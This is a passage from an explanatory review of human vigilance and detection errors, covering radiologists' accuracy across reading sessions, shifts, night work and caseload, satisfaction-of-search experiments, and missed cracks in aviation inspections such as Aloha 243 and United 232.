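Readers were probably no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue at the end of a session than at the beginning. The share of correct decisions rose, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe as an improvement in accuracy. But the readers' criterion also became stricter, which alone can raise that share, and d′ showed no matching change.

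The change is harmless only if readers don't miss more cancers. For every five additional women examined, the odds that a reader found a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded from the 10th woman to the 200th, that factor implies about 7 per cent fewer cancers found, with an interval from 20 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more. The study therefore rules out a collapse in detection but not the loss of one cancer in ten. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers examine up to 200 women in a row if they wish. A programme that worries more about missed cancers than about unnecessary tests might want a narrower interval first.

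### The case-order trial

The English data come from a randomised trial described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014). In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately, and they normally read a batch in the same order. If both become less accurate towards the end of the batch, they will be least accurate for the same women.

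In the trial, software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers went forwards, both went backwards, only the first went backwards, or only the second did. A reader going backwards therefore couldn't tell whether the other was too. If detection declined over the course of a batch, opposite orders should have led to more disagreements between the readers and more cancers found, because the two readers would detect cancer best in different women.

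Having the two readers go through a batch in opposite orders made no difference to the number of cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give an odds ratio of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). However, the median batch had only 35 women, which takes 20 to 40 minutes to read. Reversing the order also can't help much against a decline that builds up over several batches, since both readers may be in their second hour in either order. Looking for that decline required the later analysis of sessions of up to 200 women.

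The order of the appointments can't explain the fall in recalls, because readers going forwards and readers going backwards both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on. If women with suspicious mammograms had tended to have the earliest appointments, and the readers themselves hadn't changed, those going forwards would have recalled fewer women over time and those going backwards would have recalled more. The published comparison covers the first 60 positions in a batch.

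The recall rate might also have fallen because quick readers with low recall rates did the longest sessions, and only they were left by the 200th woman. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, and the recall rate still fell. Neither check accounts for readers being free to stop on a bad day, so a compulsory session of 200 women might produce more misses, as might a compulsory hour of baggage screening.

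### The Norwegian data

Norway's results look less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women screened between 2012 and 2018. They treated a gap of 15 minutes as a break, and adjusted for the time of day, the day of the week and differences between radiologists. The last two columns below are calculated from their adjusted rates using the signal detection formulas.

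| Position since last break | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 3.8 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 3.6 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Hits and false alarms fell together while d′ hardly changed and the criterion rose steadily, so the change was almost entirely a shift in criterion. The radiologists' median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17 per cent of the fall in cancers found.

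The hit rates in the table are too high, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it excluded cancers that both missed and that came to light later. Norwegian radiologists normally read in the order of the examinations, so if both become less willing to flag cases late in a batch, they will miss some of the same cancers, and the figures will leave those out. This may already be happening, since cancers found fell by about 0.4 per 1,000 readings between the 10th and 200th positions, while recorded misses rose by only 0.09. The rest of the fall means that either both radiologists missed more cancers at later positions or there were fewer to find.

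Radiologists in Norway found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch and 3.8 after the 66th, but part of this drop probably occurred because the later positions contained fewer cancers. Backmann and colleagues think radiographers or the first reader sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, which the next reader then took first. They left the first three positions out of the adjusted analysis. But if some of these cases were read fourth or tenth, the later positions would still contain fewer cancers than the early ones, and no radiologists in Norway read the batches in reverse order, which would have allowed a check.

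### One change of criterion in both countries

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter about which women they flagged, and that Norway's readers missed more additional cancers because their cut-off was stricter to begin with. A reader who raises the cut-off stops flagging the women just above the old one. If the old cut-off was very lenient, nearly all of those women are healthy and the reader misses few additional cancers, but if it was already strict, more of them have cancer.

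The reasoning is sound, but it does not fit the false alarm rates very well. English readers started the day with a false alarm rate of about 4.7 per cent, slightly lower than the Norwegian 5.2 per cent. If anything, that makes the Norwegian radiologists more lenient, so they should have lost fewer cancers. The two rates are not strictly comparable, though. Norway counts a score of "probably benign" as a positive reading and sends the case for discussion, and the countries also differ in how often they screen women and how common cancer is among the women screened.

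A simpler possibility is that the two countries' results do not conflict. The English estimate implies that readers find about 7 per cent fewer cancers at the 200th woman than at the 10th. The Norwegian estimate implies 10 per cent fewer, which is well within the English margin of error.

A shift in criterion would also cause a loss of roughly this size in England. The English false alarm rate fell from 4.7 per cent in the first 30 cases of the day to 3.5 per cent in cases 91 to 200. If a reader started with a hit rate of 81 per cent, the figure for the whole English programme, a criterion shift large enough to produce that fall would lower the hit rate to about 77 per cent, so the reader would find about 5 per cent fewer cancers. The true loss could be smaller if most tumours are either obvious or nearly invisible, because a slightly stricter criterion would then affect few of them.

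Readers may also be stopping their search sooner, as in the two-threshold model of rare targets, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose extending to time on task. They point out that experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram contains something abnormal. A reader with that first impression may lose little by searching more briefly. English readers also spent longer on each case than Norwegian readers, so they had more time to spare.

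### Laboratory sessions and the laboratory effect

Detection has fallen more in some laboratory studies. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed data from six experiments, two of which they combined. None of the six was designed to study time on task. The changes below are in percentage points from the beginning of a session to the end.

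| Images in one session | Share abnormal | Change in hit rate | Change in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | 41% | +15 | −8 |
| 50 mammograms | 76% | −7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | 50% | −1 (not significant) | −27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | 50% | −8 | −5 (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | 50% | −41 | −3 (not significant) |

Readers became 9 to 23 per cent faster in every experiment that recorded times. In the three longest sessions, there was some sign that readers adopted a stricter criterion, had fewer hits or both. In the shortest session, readers clearly improved, perhaps because they were still getting used to the test.

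In the CT study, readers rated 10 per cent of the scans that contained a nodule, a small lump in the lung, as certainly clear in the first 25 cases and 41 per cent in the last 25. The images scrolled past at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention slipped could not go back. This made the task much more like Mackworth's clock test than ordinary mammogram reading. However, the experimenters used only a few different case orders, so some of the later nodules may have been harder to see.

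Radiologists may perform differently in tests than at work, which researchers call the laboratory effect. In a test, no patient is at risk, the radiologists know they are being studied, and about half the cases are abnormal. In 2014 Taylor-Phillips's group expected any real decline to be larger in the clinic, because performance should change more over a session when targets are rare. Ten years later the group found no significant fall in cancers detected in the clinic. A decline measured in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to the size of any decline at work. This is also a problem for research on whole working days, much of which relies on test sets.

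### Accuracy before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, tested 40 radiologists, half of them residents still training in the specialty. Each looked at 60 bone examinations, half with fractures, once before and once after a day of clinical reading. Average accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852. After work they also felt more tired, and their eyes focused less accurately.

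The accuracy figure is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible criterion. It equals the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal image. At 0.885 the reader misranks about 11 or 12 such pairs in 100, and at 0.852 about 15. If both evidence curves are normal and equally wide, d′ drops from about 1.70 to 1.48. The measure does not depend on where a reader sets the criterion, so extra caution can't explain the fall. In this respect, a day's work had a different effect from a long session of mammograms.

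The average working day in the experiment was about eight hours, according to HealthLeaders, and many radiologists work longer. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that residents lost more accuracy than qualified radiologists did, and that studies from the 1970s and 1980s had conflicting results on whether detection falls by the end of the day.

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 22 radiologists and 22 residents look for lung nodules in a second experiment, reported in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012). Accuracy again fell after work. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that it fell from 79 to 75 per cent among the residents, with no such drop among the qualified radiologists.

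Krupinski and colleagues found that radiologists' search times did not change on ten scans they could scroll through freely, and suggest that controlling the display may help radiologists resist fatigue. But all ten scans contained a nodule and the test measured only speed, so it gives no direct evidence that accuracy held up.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also describe a third experiment, in which 20 radiologists read scans of badly injured patients after eight hours of work. Their accuracy for major fractures was 0.945, against 0.944 for 20 similar radiologists who were fresh when tested in earlier studies. The three results suggest that an ordinary working day reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, and that inexperienced readers are the most likely to become less accurate.

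### Errors late in long shifts

Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, studied a year of work at a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read images remotely. Of 2,922,377 examinations, 4,294 had a major discrepancy, meaning that a later review disagreed with the first reading on something important. These errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

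An average error time of nearly nine hours is much later than the five hours expected if radiologists read at a steady rate through a ten-hour shift and were equally accurate throughout. But this average doesn't account for how many examinations they read in each hour. If they read most examinations late in the shift, most errors would occur then even if accuracy stayed constant.

A smaller study by Ruutiainen and colleagues, which Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, avoids this difficulty because it reports error rates. It covered 8,062 examinations that ten residents read while working more than ten hours in a row. The rate of major discrepancies was 2 per cent in the last two hours of the shift and 1 per cent before that. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the study included only ten residents, but the result supports the idea that accuracy falls after about ten hours.

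### Night work and lost sleep

The end of a long shift often falls at night, when a radiologist may also be short of sleep. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) compared error rates around the clock, and *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) reports the figures. For ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13 per cent by day and 0.14 per cent overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, which are more complex, it was 0.15 per cent by day, 0.20 in the evening and 0.23 overnight. Compared with daytime work, overnight work was associated with one extra major discrepancy per 10,000 examinations in the simpler group and eight in the more complex group.

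AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a similar pattern in 10,090 body scans read outside normal hours by 32 radiologists who had completed their residency. Neither study can fully separate the effects of the reader's condition from those of the cases, since patients who need a scan at three in the morning tend to be more seriously ill.

An experiment with fixed images removes that difference. Tarek Hanna's group tested 12 radiologists, seven of them residents. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that accuracy was 0.926 in the daytime and 0.806 after a night shift. According to Aquino and colleagues, both tests followed a nine-hour shift, so hours worked can't explain the drop. The remaining possible explanations are the time of day, lost sleep and whatever had happened during the shift. The test was short, with 15 fractures and only five normal images,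 so the size of the drop is uncertain.

After the night shift, the radiologists took longer over each case (35.9 seconds, compared with 24.8) and took longer to first look at the fracture. Radiologists speed up over a reading session, so this slowdown is one of the clearer signs that fatigue is distinct from time on task.

Ordinary night shifts differ from day shifts in several ways. Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*, followed 23 residents through both. Night shifts averaged 11.9 hours and 78 examinations, compared with 9.5 hours and 29 examinations for day shifts. The residents slept about 6.0 hours between night shifts and 6.4 between day shifts, and they did worse on two of six cognitive tests after night shifts. More errors on night shifts like these could be due to the hour, the length of the shift,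 the caseload or the lack of sleep.

The pattern can disappear when night shifts are easier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, studied 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists at a hospital in Shanghai. Senior radiologists corrected 25.09 per cent of the daytime reports and 21.91 per cent of the night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The correction rate fell in the second half of a shift, from 28.9 to 22.2 per cent by day and from 22.9 to 19.0 per cent at night.

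The Shanghai radiologists had at least 24 hours of rest before each night shift, and their workload fell from about 30 reports an hour before 2 a.m. to about 10 an hour afterwards. The results may therefore mean that night work does little harm to rested people with a lighter load. Another possible explanation is that the senior radiologists, who checked the reports during their own shifts, were also tired and overlooked more of the mistakes.

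In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) counted discrepancies in 993 CT and MRI scans that residents in Nottingham had read over 21 nights. Consultants checked the residents' reports the next morning. The discrepancy rate varied from hour to hour but did not rise consistently towards morning. Discrepancies serious enough to affect treatment occurred in 33 of the 561 scans reported before 2 a.m. (5.9 per cent) and in 23 of the 432 reported later (5.3 per cent). The sample is too small to rule out a rise of about two percentage points, which would matter to patients.

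Aquino and colleagues report a study of pediatric radiologists in which the rate of reports needing correction was lowest between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though the radiologists working then handled the most cases per hour. Some hospitals leave night work to a dedicated team, and people who find nights hard tend to leave such jobs, so the radiologists who remain may cope unusually well. The effect of night work seems to depend a good deal on who is working, how much sleep they have had and how busy they are.

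### Caseload

The effect of caseload is the hardest of these to judge from error records, because busier shifts offer more chances for error. A shift of 200 examinations offers ten times as many as a shift of 20, so busy shifts will be overrepresented among shifts with errors even if radiologists are no less accurate on them. In the teleradiology study, shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts, but this difference alone doesn't show that heavy workloads cause errors.

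The size of this effect depends on how much the volume varies. Here the mean was 68 examinations per shift and the standard deviation was about 60. If every examination had the same small chance of an error, however busy the shift, the shifts with errors would average about 68 + 60²/68, or 121 examinations. Hanna and colleagues observed almost exactly that average, so their volume figures are not evidence that radiologists were less accurate per examination on busy shifts.

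Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, calculated errors per examination from 643 errors made by brain and spine specialists at an American hospital between 2014 and 2020. The rate was 1.34 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 19 examinations, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts of more than 28. On shifts of 67 to 90 it reached 3.03, which is 126 per cent higher than the lowest rate (the article mistakenly says 226 per cent). On the few shifts with more than 90 examinations, it was 2.07.

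This is better evidence that accuracy falls as caseload rises, though the size of the effect is doubtful. The hospital detected only a fraction of its radiologists' errors, and the researchers chose the boundaries between the groups to maximize the statistical difference, which tends to exaggerate it. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports an earlier analysis by Ivanovic's group in which errors were also more likely when a radiologist had spent longer on an examination. This is presumably because difficult cases take more time and are easier to get wrong, so a department can't judge its radiologists' care by their speed alone.

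Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift. Their analysis did not include shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours. Twenty-four examinations would mean four an hour on the shortest shift and two an hour on the longest, so the study can't show whether the total number of examinations or the hourly pace matters more.

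## Missing a second fault after finding the first

Radiologists miss abnormalities because of fatigue and heavy caseloads, but they are also more likely to miss one when they have already found another in the same image. This effect is called satisfaction of search. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, attribute up to a third of certain radiological reading errors to it.

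The vigilance decrement builds up over many items, but satisfaction of search can occur within a single item, after one target has been found. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing people the same faint target at random points in a session, sometimes with an obvious target beside it and sometimes without. Average time on task is then the same in both conditions, so it can't explain a difference in detection.

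Radiologists described the effect in the 1960s. Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 suggested that a radiologist who finds one abnormality feels satisfied that the image makes sense and stops looking. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from that explanation, which nobody tested for about 30 years. Psychologists now often prefer "subsequent search miss", which doesn't imply a cause.

### Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray

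Berbaum, Franken and colleagues ran the first experiment, published as *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They added a simulated lung nodule to chest X-rays, away from any real abnormality, and compared how well radiologists detected the real abnormalities with and without it, ignoring responses to the nodule itself. Accuracy for the real abnormalities fell significantly when the nodule was present. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve of hits against false alarms, so extra caution alone could not explain the fall.

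In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, Samuel and colleagues (1995) tested eight radiologists and found that real abnormalities made nodules added to the images harder to detect, but the nodules did not affect detection of the real abnormalities. They concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones.

The effect had changed by the time the Iowa group repeated its experiment with digital images. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule didn't affect their accuracy, but it made them more reluctant to report anything else. Hits for the real abnormalities fell from about 35 to 29 per cent, and false alarms from about 12 to 8 per cent. These figures are midpoints between the strictest and most lenient criteria in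 the radiologists' confidence ratings. When the researchers reanalysed their older data, they found the same reluctance along with a loss of accuracy. They don't know why accuracy no longer fell in the new experiment, but they suspect changes in how radiologists train and work.

### Stopping too soon

*Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991) found that radiologists spent the same total time on images with no abnormalities, one or two, which suggests that they did not stop looking after finding the first. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. On average, radiologists found the nodule added to the image after 18 seconds and the real abnormality after 25.

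Eye-tracking supported the same conclusion. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998), 20 radiologists looked at the area around a missed abnormality for an average of 7.8 seconds when the image had a nodule and 7.5 seconds when it did not. Someone who looks at an abnormality for that long without reporting it has either failed to recognise it or dismissed it. Results like these turned many researchers against the original explanation, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes it as incorrect.

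But radiologists do search less in some kinds of image. In abdominal X-rays taken with a contrast dye, they missed abnormalities in the areas without dye mainly because they spent less time looking there, according to *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1996). A 2013 study of chest CT scans, which show the body in slices, found that radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

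Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that total inspection time includes the time spent examining and reporting the first find, so people can cut short their search for a second target without finishing any sooner. To measure searching time alone, the researchers had 60 people without medical training look for semi-transparent faces in 60 pictures of forests. Some faces were easy to see, while others blended into the foliage. The same faint face appeared alone for some people and with an obvious face for others.

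Untrained people found a faint face 58 per cent of the time when it was the only face and 48 per cent when there was also an obvious one. Among 18 radiologists who did a shorter version, the figures were 69 and 50 per cent. When the untrained people missed a faint face, they had searched for 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one. People who searched longer after finding a face tended to show a smaller drop in detection, although the correlation (−0.32) accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between them.

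Stopping sooner after a find was fairly sensible in this experiment. A third of the pictures with an obvious face also contained a faint one, compared with half of the pictures without an obvious face, so people had less to gain by continuing after a find. Nobody told them these proportions, but they could have roughly learned them along the way. They may have lowered their quitting threshold after a find, much as people do when targets are rare.

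Expectations also mattered in earlier experiments. In *Generalized “satisfaction of search”*, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) were the first to show the effect outside radiology, in ten experiments with untrained searchers. The effect depended on how common each type of target was, how many targets people expected, and whether they were under time pressure or working for a reward. Fleck and colleagues suggest that an airport screener who spots a water bottle might be more likely to miss a box cutter in the same bag. Adamo and colleagues describe a later study in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

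### Similar targets and working memory

Stopping early can't explain why people miss targets they have looked at. In experiments with simple displays of letters, people had looked at about half of the second targets they missed. In Samuel's chest X-rays, they had looked at about 90 per cent. People in the letter experiments also rarely stopped searching immediately after finding the first target.

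Another explanation is that finding one target prepares people to see more of the same kind. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 different targets. People missed fewer second targets when the second shared the first's colour or category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, so a bias towards similar targets can only be part of the cause.

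The first find may also take up working memory that people need for the rest of the search. In a 2013 experiment by Cain and Mitroff, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared as soon as they clicked on it. In another study, surrounding clutter made a second target harder to find but had no such effect on a lone target. Attention also seems to lapse briefly just after a find. In *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, people searched for Ts among Ls and were more likely to miss a second T if their eyes reached it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of reaching the first. A lapse that short could cause some misses, but it can't explain why a radiologist misses an abnormality after looking at it for seven seconds.

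Adamo and colleagues combine these findings in their attentional template theory, which they described as largely untested when they proposed it in 2021. The theory is that people hold the first target in working memory as a pattern to search for, which helps them find similar targets but leaves less capacity for recognising anything else. The interference should fade as the pattern leaves working memory, so people who search for longer should make fewer errors. This would explain the link between search time and errors without assuming that people stopped searching too soon.

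People may also search less systematically after a find. In *From Detection to Disruption*, Henderson, Birch-Hurst and Clark (2026) recorded the eye movements of 178 people looking for two targets. The participants first surveyed the whole scene but did not do so again after finding the first target. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the first find biases where people look next.

The main reason people miss a second fault probably depends on the kind of work. The evidence that they stop searching early is strongest where targets are hard to separate from a busy background and time is limited. In chest X-rays, failure to recognise or report an abnormality seems to matter more.

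### Whether fatigue makes it worse

Detection of single abnormalities can fall slightly after a day's work. To test whether satisfaction of search also changes, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, gave 20 radiologists the nodule test at or near the end of a working day. Adding the nodule reduced hits for the real abnormalities from 39 to 33 per cent and false alarms from 10 to 5 per cent. These rates give a d′ of roughly 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it, so the nodule made the radiologists more cautious but no worse at telling abnormal from normal.

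The hit rate fell by about 6 percentage points, the same as in the 2015 experiment, which was not a study of fatigue. If tiredness made satisfaction of search much worse, the fall should have been larger. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that the two effects may add together, so that a tired radiologist misses more abnormalities whether or not there is another in the image. However, the comparison is rough because the two groups were made up of different radiologists. The tired group also had the higher hit rate before the nodule was added, whereas an added effect of fatigue should have made it lower.

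### Checklists, marks and separate searches

A checklist seems an obvious remedy because it prompts a radiologist to keep searching. The Iowa group's *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000) reports that adding a nodule did not reduce overall accuracy when 20 radiologists described aloud where they were looking. A smaller effect remained when the researchers compared misses case by case. They thought the radiologists might have been making up informal checklists as they talked.

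A formal checklist worked less well. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006), the added nodule again caused no significant fall in accuracy, but accuracy was poor throughout, at 0.68 compared with 0.75 in the group that had talked aloud. Removing the difference by making all reading worse does not help patients. AuntMinnie's *A checklist* reports that 18 of the 20 radiologists found the list tedious and time-consuming. They also had to look away from the image to use it, so the researchers later tried a spoken version. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016), the nodule still made radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

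Marking the first find has had mixed results. In Cain and Mitroff's experiment, turning the found target a different colour from everything else reduced the interference. But computer marks did not help radiologists in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007). The marks always pointed correctly to the added nodule, yet accuracy for the other abnormalities fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when a nodule was present. There was also some sign that radiologists were more cautious with the marks than in the earlier experiments, and the researchers thought this might mean they searched less.

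The most successful remedy so far is to split one search into several. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating* (Cain, Biggs and colleagues, 2014), people looked for Ts among similar shapes. Whenever they clicked on a target, the display disappeared and came back three to five searches later without that target. They then found the remaining faint target as often as when it had been the only one. The method also worked with US Transportation Security Administration officers.

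Cain and colleagues believe the intervening searches clear the first target from working memory. But when the display returns, people also get more time and have to decide afresh whether anything is there, so the result fits the stopping-early explanation as well. US airport screeners already do something similar when they take a suspicious object out of a bag and X-ray the bag again. A document reviewer could correct the first error, check a few other documents and then reread the first document in full, though none of these experiments used documents.

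### A report with two errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 reports, each with a wrong total on page 2 and a misquoted contract clause on page 9. The reviewer finds the wrong total in 90 of them. The misquotation is harder to spot, and the reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if they have not already found an error in that report.

If finding the total makes no difference, the reviewer will also find the misquotation in 54 of those 90 reports. If it lowers the chance of finding the misquotation to 50 per cent, about the same drop as for the faint faces, the reviewer will find it in only 45. Either way, the reviewer will find the misquotation in 6 of the 10 reports where they missed the total.

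| | First find has no effect | First find lowers the chance to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors found | 54 | 45 |
| Only the total found | 36 | 45 |
| Only the misquotation found | 6 | 6 |
| Neither found | 4 | 4 |
| Reports with at least one error found | 96 | 96 |
| Errors left, of 200 | 50 | 59 |

An audit that counts a review as successful when the reviewer finds at least one error gives a score of 96 per cent in both columns. The score would be the same if the reviewer never found the misquotation after finding the error in the total, even though 104 of the 200 errors would remain. Satisfaction of search can't lower this score because it begins only after the first find, when the review already counts as successful.

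The gap was just as wide in Hollingworth's experiment. In pictures with two faces, the untrained people found at least one 96 per cent of the time but both only 47 per cent. For the radiologists, the figures were 97 and 47 per cent.

An auditor who counts errors instead of reports sees more of the misses. The reviewer's hit rate is 75 per cent in the first column and 70.5 per cent in the second. To tell whether finding one error makes the reviewer miss the other, the auditor also needs the reviewer's hit rate for the same misquotation in reports with no wrong total. In the second column, the reviewer finds the misquotation in 51 reports out of 100, compared with 60 out of 100 when it is the only error.

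Comparing reports in which the reviewer found the total with those in which they missed it could give the wrong answer. In Hollingworth's two-face pictures, the untrained people found the faint face about 49 per cent of the time when they found the obvious one, and about 28 per cent when they missed it. This is probably because people who search a picture carelessly tend to miss both faces, rather than because finding one helps them find the other.

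## Missed cracks and the accuracy of industrial inspection

In November 1987, two inspectors at Aloha Airlines separately examined a joint in the skin of a Boeing 737. The airline found cracks there and made two repairs, but both inspectors missed other visible cracks between the repairs. Five months later, part of the aircraft's roof tore off in flight.

Accident investigators have had to explain several cases in which an inspector missed a crack. They can usually describe the working conditions in detail, but they can rarely establish the reason for the miss, because an inspection leaves little record of where the inspector looked.

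### Aloha 243 and United 232

In April 1988, the aircraft lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet while flying as Aloha flight 243. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect serious damage. The roof failed along a different joint from the one inspected in November, so the cracks missed then did not cause the failure. According to *Boeing 737-200*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a passenger who was boarding noticed a crack in the joint that later failed, but did not tell the crew.

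The November inspection followed a federal order that required inspectors to look closely at about 1,300 rivets. The order could also require them to test about 360 rivets per panel with an eddy-current probe, which induces small electric currents in the metal and senses how a crack disturbs them. Inspectors moved along scaffolding with a bright light and were sometimes roped to the hangar rafters. The airline did most maintenance at night because it needed its aircraft the next morning.

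The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) calls this work very tedious and says that someone who checks rivet after rivet without finding a crack will naturally begin to expect none. It also mentions night work, time pressure, layers of paint and poor training. The inspector who found the cracks had received only two hours of formal training in these methods. The NTSB offered all of these as possible reasons without singling one out.

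United flight 232 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989 after a titanium disk in its tail engine burst and disabled the controls. *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the NTSB's summary, reports 111 deaths. About a year and 760 flights before the crash, an inspector had missed a crack nearly half an inch long in the disk. The inspector used fluorescent penetrant inspection, in which a dye seeps into any crack and glows under ultraviolet light. Investigators later found traces of the dye's chemicals on the surface of the crack, so they knew it had been open and detectable.

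The NTSB's report on United 232 suggests several ways the inspector could have missed the crack. The disk hung from a cable, and the inspector may not have turned it to see the part the cable hid. Powder falling from the cable may have covered the crack. Inspectors also commonly found indications near the rim of such disks but rarely in the central bore, where this crack was, so the inspector may have given the bore only a quick look. Inspectors generally worked alone with little supervision, and the process had few safeguards against one person's mistake. The NTSB named inadequate attention to these human limitations as the probable cause of the accident.

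### Delta 1288 and Southwest 1380

The 1996 accident to Delta flight 1288 bears most directly on vigilance. A fan hub, the part that holds the blades at the front of an engine, broke up as the aircraft began its take-off from Pensacola, Florida. The hub had passed a penetrant inspection 1,142 flights earlier, when a crack in it already had a total surface length of 1.36 inches.

Inspecting such a hub took 40 minutes to two hours. The inspector spent about three-quarters of each shift inspecting parts and found the work tedious and monotonous, but took frequent breaks. He could not remember ever finding a crack in this type of hub, and his supervisor did not know of one either. Every suspicious mark on these hubs had turned out to be harmless.

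The NTSB's report on Delta 1288 concludes that the inspector's low expectation of finding a crack might have led him to overlook or dismiss a sign of it, and might also have reduced his vigilance. The NTSB found no evidence about whether the length of the inspection or the breaks had mattered. The report also cites a study of eddy-current inspections of aircraft skin in which detection was unrelated to how long the inspection lasted. The NTSB asked the FAA to find out how long an inspector can work before performance declines.

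There may have been nothing for the inspector to see. Water left in the crack after cleaning could have kept the dye out, or workers who turned the hub by hand could have rubbed it off. The NTSB could not identify a single reason for the miss. Citing Delta 1288 as an example of the vigilance decrement would therefore go well beyond the evidence.

In April 2018 a fan blade broke on Southwest flight 1380, and debris knocked out a cabin window, killing a passenger. The blade had passed a dye penetrant inspection at its last overhaul in 2012. The NTSB's online summary, *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*, lists the reason for the miss as unknown. Slides by its investigators, *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019), conclude that the crack was probably too small for the dye to reveal in 2012. If so, a fully attentive inspector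 would also have passed the blade. Eddy-current and ultrasonic tests, introduced after an earlier blade failure, had found cracks in 15 other blades by August 2019.

### Search and decision

These cases involve different kinds of failure, which need different remedies. In the 1970s Colin Drury, an engineer who studied factory inspectors, modelled inspection as a search followed by a decision. The inspector first looks at the right place and notices something there, then judges whether it is a fault. A quick glance at the bore of the United disk would be a search failure. The 2015 inspection of a fan blade that later broke on United flight 1175 was probably a decision failure. According to the NTSB's report, heat imaging had shown a mark at the site of the crack in both 2010 and 2015, and the 2015 inspector attributed it to paint.

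The simplest model of search assumes that the inspector glances at random, with the same small chance of hitting on the fault each time. The probability of having found it by time t is then

P(found by time t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) is the average time needed to find the fault. Suppose each glance takes 0.3 seconds and takes in a hundredth of the surface, so that τ is 30 seconds. The inspector will find 63 per cent of faults in the first 30 seconds. The next 30 seconds add 23 percentage points, the 30 after that add 9, and another 30 add only 3.

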